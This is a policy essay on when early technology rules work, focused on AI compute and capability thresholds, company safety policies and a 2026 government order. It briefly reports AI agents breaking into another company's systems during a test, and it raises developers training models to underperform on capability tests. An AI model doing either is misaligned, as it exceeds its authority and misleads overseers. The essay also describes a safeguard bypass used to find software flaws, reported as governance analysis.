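The ban on blinding lasers worked even though a rifle is an excellent substitute. Whether substitutes ruin a rule seems to depend on the rule's purpose. A rule meant to deny an enemy computing power fails if the enemy can link smaller computers into a cluster, but a ban meant to prevent one especially cruel kind of injury can work even when other weapons are available. A rule can also fail when there are no substitutes, as the truck brake standard did.

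Irreversible harm is a good reason to act early, as officials are doing with post-quantum encryption, but little in the table suggests that it makes rules succeed. Governments let the ban on bombing from balloons lapse even though deaths are irreversible. An early rule can also cause irreversible harm, for instance if a truck brake it requires fails and kills someone.

### When is an early rule worth its cost?

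A simple model can compare an early ban with a lighter rule. Suppose a ban does 1 unit of harm a year for five years, whether or not a dangerous technology arrives. If the technology arrives and there is no ban, it does 10 units of harm a year for the three years legislators need to pass a law. The ban would prevent half of that harm.

cost of the ban = 5 × 1 = 5

harm prevented if the technology arrives = ½ × 3 × 10 = 15

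The ban is worth its cost if the chance of arrival is greater than 5 ÷ 15, or one third.

Suppose the government only requires companies to report what their products can do. This costs 0.1 a year, or 0.5 in total, and lets legislators act two years sooner. Half the harm in those two years is again preventable, or 10 units. The reporting duty is worth its cost if the chance of arrival is greater than 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5 percent. If the chance is 20 percent, the ban loses 2 units on average and the reporting duty gains 1.5. The ban does better than the reporting duty only if the chance is above 90 percent.

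These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out things that could reverse the result:

- **Lost benefits.** If the ban also blocks uses worth 2 units a year, its total cost rises to 15, and it can do no better than break even.
- **Irreversible harm.** Suppose that once the harm starts, it continues for 30 years whatever legislators do. A ban that halves it prevents 150 units and is worth its cost above a chance of about 3 percent. The reporting duty prevents nothing.
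- **Lock-in.** A ban that stays in force for 31 years, like the Red Flag Act, costs 31 units. Delay can cause lock-in too, because a new industry may become strong enough to block the law for much longer than three years.

The model also assumes that companies report honestly, which Cruise did not do.

### What economists say about waiting

*The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) compares passing a law to making an investment. Lawmakers cannot recover the cost of making a law that turns out to be useless, so they may gain by waiting for more information. Fagan and Khan summarize a later version of the model, in which lawmakers have more reason to wait if they cannot recover those costs, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value is rising, and its immediate benefits are small. By that standard, Parliament perhaps should have waited until about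 2016 to limit embryo research, unless the limit's immediate political benefit also counts.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, to a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be disastrous. Some sectors cannot switch back after a disaster. Each year without a disaster is slight evidence that the technology is safe, so the best policy in the model is to start with a few sectors and speed up adoption later.

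In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the chance that the technology is disastrous to about 8 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage, and because the benefits lost in a short delay are small compared with the huge later gains. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the right values for their model are very uncertain.

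They also propose keeping the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until it seems fairly safe. Regulators would need some idea of where the harm would occur, but not of when.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects that in this model people learn about harm simply by waiting, even if nobody uses the technology, whereas many harms appear only in use. The truck brakes support his point, since their worst faults appeared only on the road. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 1 unit a year and, if it is harmful, does 4 units of damage a year. If people will learn nothing from using it, it is worth using only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If one year of full use would reveal the harm and people could then stop, a one-year trial is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 40 percent.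 If people cannot stop, Gans finds a stronger case for caution, though a limited trial may still be worthwhile.

Companies usually learn about a technology before regulators do. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) recommend letting developers experiment freely up to a hard limit, and moving it only when the regulator itself has learned more. Without a hard limit, developers who see no disaster may grow just confident enough to continue past the point where the regulator wants them to stop.

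A related paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), favors limits on the pace of development that adjust as people learn. It also says the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models "seems premature" in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The first reason is weaker than the second, because a few years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety if disasters are rare and extreme, which is the danger Koh and Sanguanmoo described.

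The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and finish developing a very advanced system within 30 months, a year longer than it would take at full speed. In the main scenario, the company would have to spend at least 17 months only on safety research to stay below the ceiling. If that research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both requirements. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the scenario relies on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

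### How much can fourteen cases prove?

Fourteen cases are too few to test five explanations properly. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no example. Some features also occur together: the limits on computers and encryption both used technical measurements and faced substitutes, so comparing results alone cannot show which feature mattered more. Eleven of the fourteen rules are American, and well-documented cases are not a representative sample.

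Choosing cases because they seem relevant to AI adds another bias. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these technologies partly because influential people were already proposing to copy the rules that govern them, and he found that none matched AI perfectly.

A single success is hard to interpret, as the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons show. In the 1960s President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever had them. Treaties probably account for some of the difference, but Kennedy may also have overestimated how many governments would want the weapons.

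The cases are therefore more useful as warnings than for estimating probabilities. People have already linked smaller machines to get around limits on computing equipment, so anyone drafting such a limit should ask whether they could do it again. How likely that is to defeat the next rule depends on the technology, so it can't be estimated from fourteen old cases.

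## What does the record imply for AI training-compute thresholds?

The AI rules that most resemble the old export limits on computers apply to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Since 2023, officials or legislators in the US federal government, the European Union, California and New York have adopted such thresholds. Like computer speed, training compute is a proxy that gets cheaper every year. But a developer whose model exceeds a threshold usually has to test it and report on it, whereas an exporter needed a license to ship a computer above the limit.

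### Why count operations?

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. For a standard language model, the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations (FLOP).

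A developer can also calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time. Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* uses this method to estimate the cost of reaching the legal thresholds. With Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 35 million chip-hours, or roughly 16,000 chips for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, plus 50 percent for bugs and breakdowns, that costs $104 million. Reaching 10^25 FLOP costs about $10.4 million.

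Compute also roughly tracks what a model can do. Researchers have found "scaling laws," in which a model makes fewer prediction errors as its training compute grows. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best available measure for picking out models that deserve a closer look. It is easy to calculate, and the company that supplies the chips can check the figure. A developer who cuts compute usually ends up with a weaker model, and small firms that can't afford large training runs avoid the paperwork. Tests of a model's abilities measure the real concern more directly, but nobody can run them until the model exists.

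Training compute is a weak proxy for a model's abilities, which are themselves a weak proxy for the harm it will do. Heim and Koessler admit this, calling compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy for risks of large-scale societal harm."

### Where are the lines?

| Rule | Line in FLOP | What crossing it triggers | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | The Commerce Secretary, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
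| EU AI Act, applied to these models since August 2025 | 10^25 | Notice to the European Commission, tests, measures to reduce risk, incident reports and cybersecurity | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member governments object |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 10^26 | A public report on each new model and reports of serious incidents, plus a published safety framework if the company's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The legislature, which gets yearly recommendations from a state agency starting in 2027 |
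| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 10^26 | Similar duties for large developers, with incident reports within 72 hours | The legislature |

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk," the AI Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm, but the company can argue that its model does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as test results and the number of users.

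A lower EU threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine which models count as general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Stack reported in 2025 that Epoch AI had found at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might be.

The Commission began enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

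Article 51(3) of the act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months. This is much quicker than amending the law. But the article sets no date for a review, and "when necessary" gives the Commission wide discretion to decide that a change isn't needed yet.

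The American order was even easier to change, which also made it easy to revoke. The Commerce Secretary was supposed to update the compute threshold regularly, but a new president revoked the order on his first day in office.

### How good were the forecasts of model numbers?

When negotiators agreed on the EU's compute threshold in December 2023, the Commission said the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. In March 2024 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it expected when drafting the law.

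Clark was right about the direction. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025, after an average of about two a month during 2024. Epoch AI's detailed list has 33, from 12 developers, including France's Mistral, China's Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Some of these developers may not offer their models in Europe, so the EU may have fewer to regulate. Clark gave no figure or date, which made his prediction easy to satisfy.

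The count of 33 is uncertain. Epoch rates only nine of its estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative, and it lists 22 more models that it couldn't confidently rule out. Where a developer revealed too little, Epoch often estimated compute from the model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Estimates made this way also can't be used to check whether compute tracks ability, because Epoch made them by assuming that it does.

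Two groups published projections in the spring of 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, then divided that computing power among large and small models in the proportions seen since 2017. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from spending on the largest training run. The table's ranges are 90 percent intervals for Kumar and Manning, and run from the "conservative" to the "aggressive" scenario for Epoch AI.

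| Projection | Line | By when | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Only Epoch's forecast for the start of 2027 can be compared with outcomes soon, and outsiders won't be able to check it properly because AI companies mostly don't publish their training compute. Ritchie found in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026) that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough public estimate. Epoch's mid-2025 count therefore seems to be the latest usable one.

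The older estimates also have wide margins and can be off by a factor of 30 or more, according to *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026). A model estimated at 10^25 might have used 3 × 10^23, far below the EU threshold, or 3 × 10^26, above California's.

Steady growth in training compute is also uncertain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in the growth of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Companies had run short of chips and found cheaper ways to improve their models. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Hardly anyone outside the companies knows whether the biggest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, as they did on average from 2020. If they have, the largest is now around 5 × 10^27 FLOP,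 or 500 times the EU threshold.

Regulators are better placed than researchers to know which models cross the compute threshold, because companies must notify the European Commission when theirs do. *Article 52* of the EU AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. A complete list would show how many models the EU regulates as systemic risks, but not how much compute each one used.

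### The 2026 dispute over the EU line

In February 2026 the Commission seemed ready to reconsider the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of it among the year's priorities. Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, though experts and several EU governments had urged one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models might cross the threshold in the coming months.

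Enforcement began in August, and as of early December 2026 the line apparently still stands at 10^25.

People who want a higher line can point out that 10^25 was about the training compute used for the best models of 2023, and that those models have been in wide use for years without causing a catastrophe. They can also point out that the Commission's evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) for 165 models. The argument against a change is that companies have planned around the existing number, and moving it midway through the first year of enforcement would make the law less predictable.

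Covering extra models is a fairly mild problem if most of them need only a brief review. A more serious objection to raising the threshold is that developers keep learning to do more with less compute.

### How fast does a fixed line drift?

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start would, after three years, take:

10^25 ÷ 3^3 = 10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 4 × 10^23

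Threefold is a realistic rate. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, or falling 2.8-fold a year. At Clark's prices, the cost of that ability would fall from $10.4 million to about $385,000, even if chips got no cheaper. After a little more than four years, a model with that ability would also fall below the EU's 10^23 threshold, and its developer might have no duties under these rules.

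So the same threshold can become both too low and too high, because more and more ordinary models cross it while models as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2023 no longer reach it. The Stanford team's range for computer exports could close from both ends in the same way.

Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving a compute threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Growing evidence that models of a certain size are safe is a reason to raise it, and so is the arrival of small companies that can't easily afford to comply. Heim and Koessler don't settle which way to move it, and I doubt anyone can without first deciding what the threshold is for.

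If people fear the unfamiliar abilities of the strongest models, the compute threshold should rise as those models are trained with more compute. But it should fall if they fear one particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and training a model with that ability comes to take less compute.

### What else loosens the link?

Better algorithms weaken the link gradually. Three newer techniques can weaken it faster.

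Developers can let a model use more compute when someone runs it, and reasoning models generally do better on hard problems when they get more time. This compute doesn't count as training, so a user with a large budget may get abilities out of a model that its training compute wouldn't suggest.

Reinforcement learning adds a stage after pretraining, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, because later stages usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and 14 percent in one of the most extreme cases they knew of. But in July 2025 xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the same scale as pretraining. The EU and California had both chosen to count later training, which now looks like the better forecast.

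But counting it doesn't solve the whole problem. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models in the world, at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the base model, a third of the EU threshold, and reinforcement learning added fairly little.

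In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The EU counts the compute used to generate such training data, but that is tiny compared with the compute used to train the large model. New York legislators tried to address this in a bill they passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

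Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it could be as capable as models above the EU threshold even though its training compute is well below it.

### How do the AI lines compare with the MTOPS limits?

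| | Computer export limits | Training-compute lines |
|---|---|---|
| What the number describes | The speed of a machine, which engineers calculate from its specifications | The work that went into a model, which the developer's records show |
| Where the number came from | A study of computer markets and military uses | Roughly half of GPT-4's compute for the EU, and five times GPT-4's for the American lines |
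| How often it changed | Seven times in eight years | Not yet, apart from the revoked American order |
| How people get more from less | Linking slower machines | Longer reasoning, reinforcement learning and distillation |
| Which way it should move | Up, as fast machines spread | Up or down, depending on the danger |
| What happens above the line | The exporter needs a license | The developer mostly has to report and test |

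AI thresholds will probably go out of date sooner than the computer limit did. That limit rose 974-fold in ten years, and the largest training runs would grow by the same factor in a little over four years if they grew fivefold a year. An inspector can also learn less from a finished model than from a computer, because nobody can determine a model's training compute by examining it. The firm that supplied the chips can help, but only if regulators know which firm that was.

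The last row of the table matters most. A badly set export limit either cost companies sales or let them export computers that could not be recovered. If a reporting threshold is too low, some companies have to write reports about harmless models and officials have to read them. That is a nuisance, but the reports also provide evidence for moving the threshold. The Commerce Department lacked such evidence when it accepted the industry's forecast about Itanium servers.

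One American rule did restrict models based on their training compute. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which used 10^26 FLOP to define "controlled models." Companies would have needed a license to export some of these models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to many countries. In May 2025, just before most of the framework was due to apply, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind it. The framework would have shared the main weakness of the MTOPS limits, because a foreign developer with a better algorithm or a distilled model could have matched a controlled model without importing it.

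The EU's power to restrict access is less of a worry, because officials can look at the particular model first.

### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B. Llama was released seven months after Falcon and, by the usual formula, used about a fifth of the training compute. Hooker recommended thresholds that change over time and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

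Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges the purpose of the thresholds. They want compute to serve as an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look. Tests of the models' abilities would then determine which safeguards a developer needs. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided officials can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hooker's examples are a strong argument against judging a model's safety by its compute, but Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a filter to decide which models to test. Tests can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but nobody has to test a dangerous model below it, so the danger may not come to light until someone gets hurt.

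A threshold that moves with the frontier would at least keep the workload steady. Kumar and Manning expect a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, whereas the number above a fixed threshold grows faster every year. Experts once suggested tying the export limit for computers to the list of the 500 fastest, which is a similar approach.

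But that list was public, and the size of the largest training run usually isn't. A moving threshold also stops covering models that have become no safer. If the frontier grows fivefold a year, a model that matches today's largest run falls below the threshold after about 17 months. This approach suits people who worry about new and unfamiliar abilities, but it is a bad fit for a specific danger that remains when stronger models appear.

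Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The trigger would be something like a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. One advantage of this approach is that it works whether the company uses its computing power for pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. The rules can also cover how a company protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally before release, which are facts about the company more than about any one model.

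Company size is also a proxy. A size-based rule could miss a small firm that distills a powerful model or adapts one that somebody else has published. California already combines size with compute, putting its heaviest duties on developers with both a model above 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in revenue. But by the spring of 2025 Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion and had nothing to sell. A company like that could train an enormous model and still avoid the heaviest duties, so spending would be a better test than revenue.

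For the EU, a sensible compromise would be to raise the automatic compute threshold and rely more on the Commission's power to designate smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. An advisory panel of 60 independent experts can alert officials to such models, and it recently held its first meeting, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But officials would need clear criteria for designating a model. According to LexisNexis, the internal note that made the compute threshold a priority for 2026 listed work on the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks that could wait.

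## What does the record imply for AI capability thresholds?

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, whereas a compute threshold measures how much computation went into training it. The developer writes this description in advance, tests each new model against it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model meets it. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

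Under a capability threshold, a test result triggers the safeguards, so nobody has to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive. But the people writing the policy still have to forecast which abilities will be dangerous and which safeguards will be adequate. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined the nearer safeguard levels in detail and left the later ones mostly undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more.

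### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. In American aviation, for example, a failure that prevents a safe landing should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour. An AI risk threshold might require that releasing a model raise the chance of a successful biological attack by no more than 0.01 percentage points.

Two models can have the same abilities but pose different risks. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable has much stronger safeguards and is available to the public, while Mythos went only to selected organizations.

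Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. But nobody can yet estimate the risks from AI reliably, and a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds when choosing capability thresholds, then base most decisions on capabilities. They also argue that regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

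### How company policies gained legal force

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, developers define tiers of risk and say which risks they will accept. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how the company meets both sets of requirements. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control.

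A company can now break the law by breaking its own published promise. But companies still write most of the thresholds, so these rules do little to stop a company from weakening a threshold before its models reach it.

### The first close calls

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They included programs that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 was capable enough to need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on the safeguards early because it expected one of its next models to reach the threshold.

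Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies acted on a doubt without waiting for proof, which is how the thresholds should work.

Both had loosened their policies that spring. In March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before its models reached the level below. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that those few hardly changed the overall risk. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post from around the same time, criticized the company.

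Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI changed its policy in April. The company had ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar.

### Why did Anthropic drop its pause commitment?

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it could not build those safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment. It now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping the ASL-3 safeguards, from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

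Anthropic gave several reasons. If it paused and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace. A single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later levels, such as security against the most capable governments. The thresholds were also much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

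Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They point out that since 2024 a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so the promise was always weaker than it sounded. They add that if crossing a threshold triggers a pause, a company has a reason not to admit that its model has crossed it. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

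The argument about rivals resembles Judge Leventhal's worry in 1973 that if Ford obeyed the exhaust limits and the government then relaxed them for General Motors, Ford would lose customers for having complied. A binding rule for every developer would solve that problem, which a company's own policy cannot do. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for such a rule. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to let competitors coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

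Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says it will hold back an extremely capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, provided it clearly leads the field. It will also delay if all its competitors have strong safeguards and it has fallen behind them. Both promises depend on Anthropic knowing a good deal about its competitors' models.

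### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining the point at which AI speeds up AI research dangerously.

| Version | What a model would have to do |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A second, higher threshold required a dramatic acceleration of progress |
| February 2026 | Compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
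| April 2026 | Double the pace of progress in AI capabilities, which the company distinguished from doubling researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or plausibly account for much of a doubling in the pace of progress that looks likely to accelerate further |

Doubling the pace is a demanding test. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient:

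normal year = 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress

doubled pace = 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress in one year

Researchers who worked twice as fast would not necessarily meet the doubling test. The July version also says that a model does not meet the test if it merely keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement. That is defensible, but a company could come to rely heavily on AI systems for research without meeting the test.

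The February change removed the entry-level researcher threshold, and its timing looks bad. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments. Anthropic did not stop looking for the danger, though, because it had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

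### Hacking ability in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). It shared the model with a limited group of organizations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. About 200 firms had access by June.

Anthropic held back a model because of its hacking ability, although no capability threshold required it to. The company's policy concentrated on biological weapons and automated research. It had never had a formal threshold for hacking, and the February rewrite had removed even its references to cyber operations. The decision suggests that Anthropic's judgment mattered more than its list of thresholds.

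OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes a threshold for hacking. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, would reach this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. OpenAI limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

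The threshold delayed parts of the work and led to stronger safeguards, but it did not keep the model off the market for long. OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough. When it tested attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. Other protections might have caught some of the rest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some training, but the company ordered that pause after its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

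The companies mostly kept their promises to add safeguards, sometimes before they were sure they had to. But they rewrote promises that might have stopped them from releasing a model while rivals went ahead.

### The government order of June 2026

The US government then took a different approach and restricted two models that already existed. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

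Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

*Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) calls the order the government's most significant intervention yet in an AI company's operations. On June 26 officials let Anthropic restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and agencies. They lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter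 also stopped more harmless requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, as *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reports.

0xjet (2026), in *Export controls on strategic computing*, compares the order with the old MTOPS limits on computers. One lesson from those limits clearly applies, which is to check whether foreigners can get the same capability elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If so, foreigners without access to Fable could still have produced everything in the Amazon report using other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. Officials could also reasonably have worried that someone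 would find a worse way around the safeguards, since Anthropic itself expected this to happen eventually.

Acting on an existing model requires no forecast. Officials also reversed this order in 18 days, while the 7,000 MTOPS limit lasted three and a half years. But they published no standard that the models had failed, so the next developer could not tell what would bring a similar order. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that experts were confused about what made these two models uniquely risky. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request.

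President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that set up voluntary government vetting of the most powerful models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), both companies wanted officials to make the vetting a regular process because they disliked case-by-case decisions. A published threshold with outside testing would create a regular process and still let officials act on evidence about a particular model.

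### Is it too early to write AI rules?

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that lawmakers should not wait for observed harm. They count predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, and they warn that early choices about a technology are hard to undo. They also want lawmakers to be able to change both a threshold's metric and its value.

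In his July 2025 essay *A Moving Target*, Leicht doubts that anyone knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively. He argues that laws depend on unreliable snapshots of technical trends. For example, the drafters of the EU's AI Act first targeted particular uses of AI, then added rules for general-purpose models. Developers then began getting better results by letting models use more computation to answer.

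Leicht is also skeptical of laws that take effect only when AI reaches a specified capability. Companies cannot plan for a vague condition, and if the condition is a precise test, a developer can train a model to do badly on it to escape the rule. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing at first. Leicht still opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, and he supports transparency rules because they are useful whatever form AI takes.

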